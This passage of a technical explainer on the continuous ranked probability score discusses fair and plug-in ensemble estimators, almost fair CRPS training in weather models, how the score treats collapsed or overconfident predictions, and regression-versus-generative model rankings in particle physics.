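The last column of the table covers the case where a forecaster chooses the $m$ values deliberately. Jochen Bröcker showed in 2012 that the plug-in estimate is lowest on average when the values are the quantiles at levels $(i-\tfrac12)/m$, for $i$ from 1 to $m$. With one value, this is the quantile at level one half, which is the median. The output of a well-trained regression model is therefore the best possible ensemble of size one, while a single draw from a generative model is a random one. Because both outputs are single numbers, the plug-in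 estimate for each is the absolute error.

Adding test cases does not remove the bias. In simulations with normal outcomes, Zamo and Naveau found that the average plug-in estimate for ten draws stabilized after about 300 cases, but an accurate value required larger ensembles. By the factor above, a perfect model's average score with ten draws settles 10% too high.

### The fair estimator

The tendency towards distributions that are too narrow affects rankings as well as training. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, considers a standard normal outcome and ensembles drawn from normal distributions with the correct mean. The plug-in estimate is lowest on average when the ensemble's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.38 with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight.

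Ferro calls a score fair if, on average over random ensembles and outcomes, no distribution for the members scores better than the distribution of the outcome. For the CRPS, the fair score is the unbiased version that leaves out the self-comparisons:

$$\mathrm{fCRPS}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^m|x_i-x_j|$$

The members 2, 4 and 9 had an average error of 2.667 from the observed 5, and the double sum was 28. The fair score divides 28 by 12 instead of 18, which gives a spread term of 2.333 and a score of 2.667 − 2.333 = 0.333, compared with 1.111 for the plug-in estimate. The difference between the two estimates always equals the fair spread term divided by the number of members, $m$, so it is large here with only three members. An analyst who knows that term can convert one estimate into the other.

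With one member, the formula divides zero by zero. Ferro shows that no other formula for scoring a single draw can make drawing from the true distribution score better than every alternative. Suppose a score depends only on a single draw $x$ and the outcome. Its average over outcomes is a function of $x$ alone and is lowest at one or more values of $x$. A model that always outputs one of these values does at least as well as a model that draws from the true distribution. The two can tie only if every value that could be drawn from the true distribution has the same average score, in which case the score cannot distinguish a good distribution from a bad one with the same possible values.

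A point prediction doesn't need the correction. A deterministic regression model gives the same number every time it runs, so its spread is known to be zero, and the fair score of two or more identical copies is still the absolute error. An analyst can therefore compare a regression model's MAE with a generative model's average fair score, even if the generative model made only two draws per case. For the normal outcome, a perfect generative model scores 0.564 on average, compared with 0.798 for the best point prediction.

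Zamo and Naveau recommend the fair estimate for estimating how well a system would do with unlimited members, and the plug-in estimate for judging the ensemble actually issued. *Ensemble forecasts*, in the scoringrules documentation, makes the plug-in estimate the default because people who act on a forecast have only its members, not the distribution behind them. That reasoning suits a weather centre that sends out a fixed set of forecasts, but it applies less well to comparing generative models, where the number of draws is often just the evaluator's choice.

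In a comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, Ferro found that the correction lowered one score from 51 to 49 millimetres per month and the other from 42 to 39, which left their ranking unchanged. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), which presents a machine-learning weather model, uses the fair score to compare ensembles of different sizes. Because the model's ensemble has 51 members, switching to the plug-in estimate would change its headline improvement over each reference forecast by at most 0.56 percentage points. With five members, the plug-in estimate's bias for a perfect model would be 20%.

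The fair score is right on average but can be imprecise in a single case. Zamo and Naveau held one outcome fixed and drew a thousand ensembles of each size. With 100 members, half of the fair estimates were within about 7% of the exact score, and using 300 members only narrowed this to about 4%. Averaging over cases reduces the noise, so an evaluator who can make only a limited number of draws can often use a few on each of many cases.

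Sorting the members, which makes the plug-in estimate faster to compute, does the same for the fair one. The gap between the $i$-th smallest member and the next separates $i$ members from $m-i$, so it contributes to the distance between $i(m-i)$ pairs. For 2, 4 and 9, the gaps are 2 and 5 and each lies between two pairs, which gives 14, or 28 when every pair counts in both orders. Jordan and colleagues write the quantile form of the plug-in estimate in terms of the sorted values $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(m)}$:

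$$\text{plug-in estimate}=\frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\bigl(x_{(i)}-y\bigr)\Bigl(m\,\mathbf{1}\{y<x_{(i)}\}-i+\tfrac12\Bigr)$$

The amount of computation then grows like $m\log m$ instead of $m^2$. Koster and Krüger use an extension for members with unequal weights, which a random forest produces. Zamo and Naveau also prove that another published estimator, built from the ranks of the sorted members, equals the fair score. Two papers can therefore report the same quantity using formulas that look different.

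### Training on two members

The fair score matters even more in training, because every extra member requires another run of the model. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) notes that the fair score allows training with as few as two members. *Vernier* (2026) describes a model for local surface weather that is trained with the fair score on two members per sample.

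With two members, however, the fair score is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, because their average distance from it is exactly half the distance between them. For an outcome of 5, members at 4 and 6 get the same score as members at −95 and 105. If both members miss on the same side, the score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one, regardless of how far away the other is.

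The fair score is still lowest on average for the true distribution. A model whose distribution is too wide often produces two members far out on the same side of the observation, and those cases raise its average score. But in any single case, training may receive no signal about where a member should go.

Larger ensembles have a version of the same problem. Lang, Alexe and colleagues point out in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) that if all members but one equal the observed value, the remaining member can take any value without affecting the fair score. Developers often train large models with 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant digits, and this makes exact ties more common even for a continuous quantity.

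AIFS-CRPS is the ensemble weather model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained on a CRPS loss. For that purpose, Lang and colleagues introduced the "almost fair" CRPS, a mixture of the two estimates:

$$\mathrm{afCRPS}_\alpha=\alpha\,\mathrm{fCRPS}+(1-\alpha)\,(\text{plug-in estimate})$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.95, so the plug-in part adds a small penalty for a stray member. With two members, one exactly right and the other off by a distance $d$, the score is $0.0125d$ instead of zero. Training therefore pulls the stray member weakly toward the correct value.

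Mixing the estimates introduces a small bias towards narrow predictions, because it multiplies the fair spread term by $1-(1-\alpha)/m$, which is 0.975 for two members. If the truth is standard normal, the best centred normal prediction with two members has a standard deviation of 0.95, much closer to the true value of 1 than the 0.38 that scores best under the plug-in estimate. With four members, the best standard deviation rises to 0.98.

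Low precision creates another difficulty, since subtracting two large and nearly equal numbers can lose most of the accurate digits. Lang and colleagues therefore rewrite the loss as an average over pairs of different members, in which each pair contributes half of

$$|x_j-y|+|x_k-y|-\Bigl(1-\frac{1-\alpha}{m}\Bigr)|x_j-x_k|$$

By the triangle inequality, no pair's contribution is negative, so large positive and negative terms do not have to cancel across the sum.

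To limit computation, they trained the model with four ensemble members at a grid spacing of about 1 degree and with two at about 0.25 degrees. The trained model turns random noise into forecasts, so it can produce as many members as a user wants. In forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, it outperformed the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times. The centre has issued 51-member forecasts from it since July 2025.

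Other developers have adopted the almost fair correction. Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues (2026), in *DLESyM-Ocean*, derive several degeneracies of the fair score and train an ocean and sea-ice model on two members, also with $\alpha$ at 0.95. They apply the correction to a score that compares small patches of the map instead of single points. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) gives the same mixture for single quantities, where $\alpha=1$ gives the fair score and $\alpha=0$ gives the plug-in estimate.

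## How does the score penalise a collapsed posterior?

A predictive distribution has collapsed if it has shrunk to a point or lost some of the true posterior's modes (the separate peaks around which outcomes cluster). Because the CRPS is strictly proper, a collapsed distribution has a worse expected score than the true posterior, but the difference can be small.

### Kinds of collapse

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to arrive at 9 a.m. or 5 p.m. A model that collapses to the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given the input, predicts 1 p.m., when parcels never arrive. A model that collapses to one mode always predicts 9 a.m. A model can also keep every mode but make the distribution around each one too narrow.

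*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) studies particle collisions and includes examples of the first two kinds. Its regression models predict the mean, which lies between two modes, and a conventional solver picks one of the modes. For variational autoencoders, which compress data into a code and reconstruct the data from it, "posterior collapse" instead means that the model ignores the code.

### Why squared error rewards the conditional mean

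Let $X$ be a draw from the predictive distribution for some input, and let the outcome $Y$ have conditional mean $\mu$. The expected squared error of the draw is

$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2=(\mathbb{E}X-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

This is the expected value of the improper rule described earlier, so the model does best by putting all its probability on $\mu$. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, restate this standard result for language models that predict numbers. For the parcel, draws from the true distribution have an expected squared error of 32 squared hours, and always predicting 1 p.m. halves it to 16.

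Hu, Han and Liu (2026), in *Deterministic Prediction as Global Velocity*, note that learning the mean doesn't help when outcomes near it are rare, as they are here. The damage also shows in predictions pooled over many inputs, because conditional means leave out the variation around each mean and so vary less than the outcomes. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) describes this loss of variation in models that replace physics simulators, and contrasts it with models that ignore their input.

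Other rewards favour collapse to one mode. Suppose a language model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the correct answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Its average reward is 0.52 if it answers with those same probabilities and 0.6 if it always answers A. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that training language models to maximise expected reward can concentrate much of their probability on single outputs.

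### A normal prediction with the wrong width

Suppose the true distribution is normal with standard deviation 1, and the prediction is normal with the correct mean and standard deviation $s$. As noted earlier, the average error is then proportional to $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ and the spread term to $\sqrt2\,s$. The constant is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the expected CRPS is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(s^2+1)}{\pi}}-\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

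| Predicted spread $s$ | Expected CRPS | Excess over the truth | Excess under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 0.234 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.807 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.092 | 0.318 |
| 2.83 | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0.602 |

The 41% penalty for a point prediction shrinks by 80% when the prediction has half the true spread, because a little spread barely increases the average error while the subtracted term grows in proportion to $s$.

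A prediction with half the true spread scores only 8% worse than the true distribution, although its 90% intervals contain the outcome 59% of the time. At four fifths of the true spread, the score is only 1.1% worse and the intervals contain the outcome 81% of the time. *Generative Priors Conditioned on Natural Language for Bayesian Inversion in PDEs* (2026) warns that CRPS penalises overconfidence "only mildly", so samples close to the true value can score well even if their spread is too small to cover it. An evaluator who cares about interval coverage should measure it separately.

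The table also shows that doubling the width costs twice as much as halving it, and that a prediction 2.83 times too wide ties with a point. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS penalises excess width more for every shape of distribution. Let $G$ be the true distribution of $Y$, let $G_\sigma$ be the distribution of $\sigma Y$, and let $d$ be the divergence. The divergence is symmetric, and rescaling both distributions by $\sigma$ multiplies it by $\sigma$. So

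$$d(G_\sigma,G)=d(G,G_\sigma)=\sigma\,d(G_{1/\sigma},G)$$

A prediction that is too wide by a factor of $\sigma$ therefore adds exactly $\sigma$ times as much to the expected score as one that is too narrow by the same factor. For example, if the outcome is exponential with mean 1, predicting an exponential with mean 2 adds 0.167, and predicting one with mean 0.5 adds 0.083.

In the normal case, the CRPS favours narrow predictions over wide ones when their standard deviations are wrong by the same factor, but not when they are wrong by the same amount. A prediction whose standard deviation is too small by 0.5 has an excess of 0.046, compared with 0.028 for one whose standard deviation is too large by 0.5.

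Unlike the CRPS, the logarithmic score penalises a normal forecast more for being too narrow than for being too wide, as the last column shows. Buchweitz and colleagues prove the same for the Laplace, exponential and several other families. The asymmetry reverses for the inverse gamma distribution, and the two penalties are equal for the Cauchy.

These tendencies affect real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues compared ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states. On average, the four with the widest distributions ranked two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower.

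They also altered the temperature distributions from 30 climate models, after correcting the means. Wherever a distribution was too wide by some factor, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average CRPS divergence fell for all 30 models. Under the logarithmic score, all 30 improved when they instead took the distributions that were too narrow and made them too wide.

A narrower prediction is not necessarily safer when the forecaster is unsure of the true width. Suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. Among normal predictions centred on the true mean, the one with the lowest expected CRPS has a standard deviation of about 1.15, above the geometric midpoint of 1. Errors are larger when the true standard deviation is 2, so that case has more influence on the best width.

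### Two equally likely modes

Now suppose that the outcome is $+a$ or $-a$ with equal probability. For the parcel, $a$ is 4 hours and times are measured from 1 p.m. In this case, noted earlier, the true distribution scores $a/2$. The best point predictions are all the points from $-a$ to $a$, and each scores $a$, which is twice as much.

Averaging the modes and picking one of them receive the same penalty, which is 4 hours for the parcel, compared with 2 for the true distribution. The true CDF is one half at every threshold between the modes, and a point prediction's CDF is either 0 or 1, so the two differ by one half at each of these thresholds, whether the point is at a mode or between them. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* gives the general result that predictions tie if their CDFs have the same total squared error.

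If the prediction keeps both modes but gives one of them probability $p$, its cumulative distribution function differs from the true one by $|p-\tfrac12|$ over a distance of $2a$, so its expected score exceeds that of the true distribution by $2a(p-\tfrac12)^2$. Weights of 60% and 40% add only $0.02a$, and the excess reaches $a/2$ only when one mode is lost completely.

| Prediction | Expected CRPS | Expected squared error of a draw |
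|---|---|---|
| Both modes, equal weights (the truth) | $0.500a$ | $2a^2$ |
| Both modes, weights 70% and 30% | $0.580a$ | $2a^2$ |
| Normal with the true mean and variance | $0.602a$ | $2a^2$ |
| Uniform from $-a$ to $a$ | $0.667a$ | $1.33a^2$ |
| Point halfway between the modes | $a$ | $a^2$ |
| Point on one mode | $a$ | $2a^2$ |

The normal prediction puts 38% of its probability within $a/2$ of the midpoint, where no outcome falls, but scores only 20% worse than the true distribution. A model that predicts both modes but weights them 73% to 27% scores about the same. A good CRPS is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts separate modes. Squared error is even less useful, since it is lowest at the midpoint and gives the true distribution the same score as a single mode.

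Predicting the mean and predicting one mode score the same only when the two modes are equally likely. If $+a$ has probability 0.7, always predicting $+a$ scores $0.6a$, and predicting the mean scores $0.84a$. Squared error is still lower for the mean, at $0.84a^2$ against $1.2a^2$ for $+a$, so the two measures rank the two kinds of collapse in opposite orders.

Losing a rare mode raises the expected score only slightly. If a mode with probability $\varepsilon$ lies at a distance $D$ from the rest of the distribution and the model moves that probability to the nearest other mode, the CDF is wrong by $\varepsilon$ over the distance $D$, which raises the expected score by $\varepsilon^2D$. Losing a 5% mode 10 units away adds 0.025, one hundredth of what losing a 50% mode at the same distance adds.

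Giving each mode some width changes little. If each is normal with standard deviation $0.2a$, a model that reproduces one mode perfectly and misses the other scores $a$, the same as a point prediction at the midpoint, while the true distribution scores $0.556a$. Losing a mode therefore raises the CRPS by $0.444a$, and predicting a single normal with the right mean and variance raises it by $0.054a$. The logarithmic score separates these two failures more sharply, with increases of 24.3 and 0.94.

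Critics have also objected to how the score treats a two-mode prediction when the outcome falls between the modes. With modes of width $0.2a$, the true distribution scores $0.523a$ if the outcome is at the centre of a mode and $0.444a$ if it is at the midpoint between them, where the prediction put almost no probability. This happens because every prediction gets its lowest, and so best, score when the outcome is at its median, which here is the midpoint. *Multiplicative non-Gaussian model error estimation in data assimilation* (2018) cites a 2015 paper by Smith and colleagues for this problem and calls the resulting scores misleadingly good. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) illustrates "unfortunate" CRPS results with two bimodal forecasts that have the same shape but different centres.

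The objection is right about single outcomes, but if outcomes kept falling at the midpoint, a model that predicted the midpoint would score zero and soon overtake the two-mode model. The anomaly matters most when an analyst interprets the score of one case or compares models on only a few cases.

### Training language models on sets of answers

A language model can predict a number by writing it out, and its repeated answers to the same question form an ensemble. Park and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on tasks such as predicting a Python program's peak memory use from its code. They used reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn high rewards more likely, and sampled twelve answers per question.

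One version rewarded each answer with minus its own squared error. The other scored all twelve answers together by minus their plug-in CRPS, and credited each answer with how much including it improved that score. For a target of 5 and answers 3, 4 and 8, the CRPS is 0.889. Removing the 3 raises it to 1.0, and removing either the 4 or the 8 raises it to 1.25. So the 8 earns as much credit as the 4, although it is three times as far from the target, because it is the only answer above 5. Under squared error, the 8 would earn the least.

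On the memory task, Park and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the digits of the correct number:

| Training | Standard deviation of answers (bytes) | Mean absolute error (bytes) | Normalised CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2,070 | 29,500 | 0.071 |
| Squared-error reward | 0.002 | 29,800 | 0.072 |
| CRPS reward | 303 | 29,100 | 0.070 |

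With the squared-error reward, the model gave practically the same answer every time, as the theory predicts. The CRPS reward preserved some spread, but only about 1% of the typical error, so this model was also severely overconfident. The three CRPS values are nearly equal because all three models' predicted distributions are so narrow compared with their errors that they are close to point predictions.

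The differences in calibration were larger. After recalibrating every model's variances in the same way, Park and colleagues measured how far the coverage of 90% intervals was from 90%. Across five data sets, the average gap was 42 percentage points for the squared-error reward, 15 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3 for the CRPS reward.

The CRPS reward also gave the best CRPS on four of the five data sets. The exception was predicting how long a piece of GPU code takes to run, where ordinary fine-tuning scored better (0.307 against 0.339) even though the CRPS reward gave better point predictions. The CRPS reward produced much narrower distributions, so it was penalised heavily on a few difficult cases. Removing the worst 2% of cases reversed the ranking.

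Adding a bonus for varied answers to the squared-error reward did not produce the same gains as the CRPS reward. On the running-time task, the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.60 with the squared-error reward alone, 0.59 with the bonus added and 0.66 with the CRPS reward. Keeping the CRPS but replacing the credit for each answer's own contribution with a simpler scheme lowered the correlation to 0.62.

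Two features of this training still favour narrow distributions. First, with twelve answers, the plug-in estimate counts only eleven twelfths of the spread, so for a normal outcome the best normal prediction would have 85% of the true standard deviation. Second, the training data contain only one correct number per question. Park and colleagues point out that the CRPS for a single known target is lowest when the prediction puts all its probability on that target. A model that memorises its training data can therefore reach a perfect training score by collapsing to the correct number for each question.

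### How strongly training corrects the width

*Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) varied the weight on the spread term in a study of Lorenz '96, a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere. Larger weights stopped the ensemble members from collapsing together. Keeping the term also helped reduce the error of the ensemble mean, although the term does not measure that error.

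Weather models show a similar benefit. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares a model trained on the almost fair CRPS with a diffusion model, which generates forecasts by gradually removing noise. The CRPS-trained ensemble's spread was much closer to its actual error, while the diffusion ensemble's spread was too narrow for many variables and lead times. However, the diffusion model produced sharper and more coherent storms.

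The strength of the correction depends on the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as training adjusts a prediction. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, compare gradients for a normal prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$:

| Gradient with respect to | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
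|---|---|---|
| The mean $\mu$ | $-z/\sigma$, without limit | $1-2\Phi(z)$, between −1 and 1 |
| The standard deviation $\sigma$ | $(1-z^2)/\sigma$, without limit as $z$ grows | $2\varphi(z)-1/\sqrt{\pi}$, between −0.564 and 0.234 |

A negative gradient in $\sigma$ means widening the prediction lowers the score. If a prediction has almost collapsed, nearly every outcome is many predicted standard deviations away, and the CRPS gradient is close to −0.564. Training then widens the prediction at a steady rate. The logarithmic score widens it much faster, with a gradient roughly proportional to $1/\sigma^3$ for a given error, but a single outlier can then dominate an update.

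Brunzema and colleagues compared training with the logarithmic score and with the CRPS on models that predict how a physical system moves. One simulated system travelled around a loop at varying speed, and 82% of the training data came from its slow stretches. Models trained on the logarithmic score overestimated the noise because of the larger errors on the fast stretches. The best variance under that score is the average squared error, which a few large errors can inflate. Models trained on the CRPS estimated the noise almost correctly.

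The difference was greater when the models trained on long sequences of their own predictions, so that errors accumulated. Across 13 chaotic systems, the logarithmic score always produced infinite or undefined gradients, while the CRPS kept them finite. Although training with the CRPS was stable, the model's intervals contained the true path less often than those of a competing method on several systems.

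Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* why a strictly proper objective can still leave a model overconfident. Training uses small batches of data and can stop at a local minimum, and the model may be unable to represent the true posterior. In a simple normal example with the wrong predicted mean, they found that the energy score, which extends the CRPS to vectors, is much less sensitive to the predicted spread than their own objective. Noisy training with the energy score is therefore less likely to correct the spread.

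One paper tests a training objective that directly penalises the difference between stated and actual coverage. It adds either this objective, the energy score or a sum of CRPS values over pixels to the training of generative models for three imaging problems, including the reconstruction of MRI scans from partial measurements. The two scoring rules improved coverage but left the models overconfident on most of the problems. Only the models trained with the coverage objective passed an independent calibration test on all three, and the accuracy of their reconstructed images changed little.

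## What happens to rankings when regression and generative models are scored together?

Particle physicists often infer a quantity, $z$, from what a detector recorded, $x$. This inverse problem has no single answer when several values of $z$ could have produced the same $x$. Baattrup and colleagues argue in *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* that the usual error measures favour the wrong models in such cases. They compared regression and generative models on two of these problems, and root-mean-square error (RMSE) and the CRPS gave opposite rankings.

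### Why conditional means give too narrow a spectrum

Physicists usually care less about $z$ in a single event than about its distribution over many events, which they call a spectrum. For example, a new heavy particle might show up as a distortion in a spectrum's tail. A regression model trained on squared error learns the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[z\mid x]$, and the law of total variance relates the spread of these means to the spread of $z$:

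$$\mathrm{Var}(z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(z\mid x)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[z\mid x]\bigr)$$

The first term on the right is the average variance of the true posterior, and the second is the variance of the predictions. The predictions therefore vary less than the true values whenever the posterior has any width. If half the variance of $z$ remains once $x$ is known, the predictions of a perfect regression model have only 71% of the standard deviation of $z$. More training data cannot fix this, because the conditional means have too little spread.

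Baattrup and colleagues make the same claim for models trained on absolute error, which predict medians, but it isn't true in general. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to be "high" or "low". If $x$ is high, $z$ is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and if low, $z$ is −1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The medians are 1 and −1, so the predictions have a variance of 1, while $z$ has a variance of 0.6. The claim holds for symmetric posteriors, where the median equals the mean.

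Some developers try to repair the spectrum by adding a training penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), for differences between the distributions of predictions and true values. This penalty can spread the predictions out, but it doesn't indicate which events should get high values and which should get low ones.

### Three checks

Baattrup and colleagues propose evaluating every model in three ways. The first is the average CRPS, which for a regression model is its MAE.

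The second, spectrum fidelity, compares histograms of the predicted and true values over the test set. A regression model contributes its one prediction per event, and a generative model contributes one random draw. With $B$ bins, the measure is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{(n_b^{\mathrm{pred}}-n_b^{\mathrm{true}})^2}{n_b^{\mathrm{true}}}$$

where $n_b$ is the number of events in bin $b$. The paper gives $B-1$ as the expected value for a perfect model. This is only a rough target, because the true counts fluctuate as well as the predicted ones. If $x$ contained no information about $z$, the two histograms would be independent and a perfect model would average about $2(B-1)$. If $x$ determined $z$ exactly, it would get zero.

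The third check, coverage, measures how often regions with a stated probability contain the true value. Its summary number is the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all probability levels. Regression models that output a single number have no such regions, so this check does not apply to them.

A model can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a model that ignores $x$ and always outputs the overall distribution of $z$ has the right spectrum and coverage but a poor CRPS.

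### A synthetic problem with a known answer

In the first benchmark, $z$ is uniform between −5 and 5, and $x=z^2+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. Squaring removes the sign, so for most inputs the true posterior has two equally likely modes, near $\sqrt{x}$ and $-\sqrt{x}$.

Baattrup and colleagues trained four models on 50,000 pairs. One is an ordinary regression network. Another outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for each input. A mixture density network outputs two normal distributions with weights. The last is a normalizing flow, which turns random noise into samples through a series of invertible steps and can represent almost any shape. The results are averages over five training runs, with 10,000 test events:

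| Model | RMSE | CRPS | CRPS by hand | Spectrum $\chi^2$ (target about 49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2.877 | 2.487 | 2.50 | 434,000 |
| Normal output | 4.049 | 1.509 | 1.51 | 5,400 |
| Mixture network | 4.062 | 1.286 | 1.25 | 61 |
| Flow | 4.091 | 1.285 | 1.25 | 53 |
| Flow, samples averaged | 2.879 | 2.486 | 2.50 | 182,000 |

The "by hand" column contains the two-mode scores from the previous section ($a$ for the midpoint, $0.602a$ for the matching normal distribution and $0.5a$ for the truth), with $a$ set to 2.5, the average of $|z|$. The flow scores slightly more than 1.25 because the modes have some width. Noise of 0.5 in $x$ shifts $z$ by about $0.25/|z|$, which adds about 0.04 to the score of the true posterior. The flow and the mixture network therefore score almost as well as the true posterior.

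The flow's CRPS is about half the regression model's, which is the largest improvement over the best point prediction that the one-to-two bound allows. This benchmark is therefore an extreme case. Training on squared error does not worsen the regression model's score, because zero is both the mean and a median of the true posterior. Even so, a model that ignored $x$ and always predicted a uniform distribution from −5 to 5 would score 1.667, far better than the regression model.

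The mixture network has only 645 more parameters than the regression network and does as well as the flow. The network with a normal output also predicts a distribution, but a normal distribution has only one peak, so its spectrum is still badly wrong. In this benchmark, the shapes that a model can output matter more than whether it is a regression or a generative model. A model that can represent two peaks may still fail to learn both, as the mixture network often collapsed to one peak until the researchers started its two means at +1 and −1.

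Adding the MMD penalty to the regression model reduced its $\chi^2$ from 434,000 to 28,300 but raised its CRPS from 2.487 to 2.587. Every point between two equally likely modes has the same expected CRPS, so the increase implies that the penalty pushed some predictions beyond the modes.

The models hardly differ in coverage, with average coverage gaps between 0.006 and 0.012. Before coverage was measured, conformal calibration adjusted each model's regions using 1,000 held-out events. This procedure gives approximately correct coverage however poor the model is, and with that many events, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.01. The models do differ in the size of their regions. The 90% regions of the network with a normal output cover more than half of the range from −5 to 5, while those of the flow and the mixture network are a few times narrower and split into two intervals.

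### Why RMSE reverses the ranking

RMSE ranks the regression model first, at 2.88, and the flow last, at 4.09. The flow's RMSE is what single random draws would give. As in the parcel example, a draw from the true posterior has twice the expected squared error of the conditional mean, so its RMSE is $\sqrt2$ times as large. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves this for image restoration. Here, $\sqrt2$ times 2.88 is 4.07, close to the flow's 4.09.

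Averaging the flow's 500 samples for each event reduces its RMSE to 2.88, the same as the regression model's, but raises its CRPS to 2.486 and ruins the spectrum. The flow can therefore also produce the regression model's answer, and its rank depends on whether an analyst scores its samples or their average.

### Reconstructing top quarks

The second benchmark uses about 950,000 simulated collisions from a public data set. Each produces a top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, and its antiparticle. In the events studied, the pair decays into two charged leptons (electrons or muons), two jets of particles from bottom quarks, and two neutrinos. The neutrinos escape the detector, so physicists can infer only their combined momentum perpendicular to the beam. They also cannot tell which jet came from the top quark and which from its antiparticle. Several pairs of top-quark momenta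 may therefore fit the same measurements.

Baattrup and colleagues focus on an angle between a lepton and the top antiquark, which is related to the correlation between the top quarks' spins. An analytic solver uses the known particle masses to find up to four solutions and picks one. It finds none for about 10% of events, which the researchers left out of the comparison. The two regression models are transformers trained on squared error, one with an MMD penalty. The discrete flow applies a fixed number of invertible steps, and the continuous flow transforms noise gradually by solving a differential equation.

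| Method | RMSE (radians) | CRPS (radians) | Spectrum $\chi^2$ (target about 99) | Average coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic solver | 1.740 | 1.036 | 462 | – |
| Transformer | 1.506 | 0.943 | 14,901 | – |
| Transformer with MMD | 1.517 | 0.950 | 11,015 | – |
| Discrete flow | 1.780 | 0.552 | 262 | 0.0238 |
| Continuous flow | 1.816 | 0.566 | 224 | 0.0886 |
| Discrete flow, samples averaged | 1.264 | 0.870 | 31,950 | – |

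Without the last row, the rankings reverse as they do in the synthetic benchmark. The transformer has the lowest RMSE, but the discrete flow's CRPS is 41% lower than the transformer's. The analytic solver has the worst CRPS, although its spectrum is fairly accurate. It chooses one solution per event, which preserves the overall variety of angles, but it often chooses the wrong solution.

The last row changes the conclusion about RMSE. Averaging the discrete flow's sampled angles gives an RMSE of 1.264, well below the transformer's 1.506, so the flow scores better on both measures if its samples are averaged for the RMSE. Baattrup and colleagues explain that the transformer learns average momenta, from which they calculate the angle. This generally differs from the average angle, so a regression model trained directly on the angle might do better. The averaged flow is also a point prediction,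 and its CRPS is 0.870, so at least 0.073 of the transformer's 0.391 CRPS deficit does not come from having to give a single number.

The same pattern appears for three other quantities calculated from the momenta:

| Quantity | RMSE: transformer | RMSE: flow draw | RMSE: flow average | CRPS: transformer | CRPS: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum of the pair across the beam (GeV) | 37.0 | 38.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 12.6 |
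| Mass of the pair (GeV) | 95.2 | 148.2 | 82.3 | 69.4 | 38.4 |
| Spin correlation | 0.402 | 0.455 | 0.323 | 0.299 | 0.168 |

For the mass, the RMSE of a single sample from the discrete flow is 1.8 times that of the average of its samples, more than the $\sqrt2$ expected of a perfect model. The flow's samples therefore have too much variance, probably because of occasional extreme values, which affect RMSE more than the CRPS.

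The researchers applied the MMD penalty to the momentum across the beam and to the mass. It worked best on the momentum, where most posteriors have one mode, and reduced the spectrum's $\chi^2$ from 7,189 to 651, close to the discrete flow's 489. The researchers also tried it on the angle, but training barely reduced the mismatch.

### A periodic angle on a straight scale

The CRPS values for the angle need more caution because the paper's appendix defines the angle as the absolute difference between two directions, $|\phi_1-\phi_2|$, and does not mention a circular distance. If directions run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, this difference can be as large as $2\pi$, a full turn, which is equivalent to zero. A separation of 1 radian can then appear as 1 or 5.28, depending on where the two directions lie.

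Measuring every difference the shorter way around the circle would solve the problem, but the published errors suggest that the researchers did not do this. If they had, no error could exceed $\pi$, so the mean squared error could be at most $\pi$ times the mean absolute error. The analytic solver's mean squared error is 93% of that limit. Almost all its error would have to come from events in which the predicted and true angles pointed in nearly opposite directions, which is implausible. Some of the large errors, and some of the apparent two-mode structure, may therefore be artefacts of the scale.

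A CRPS for directions already exists. Grimit, Gneiting and colleagues (2006), in *The Continuous Ranked Probability Score for Circular Variables*, replace the absolute difference with the angular distance $\alpha$, the shorter way round the circle:

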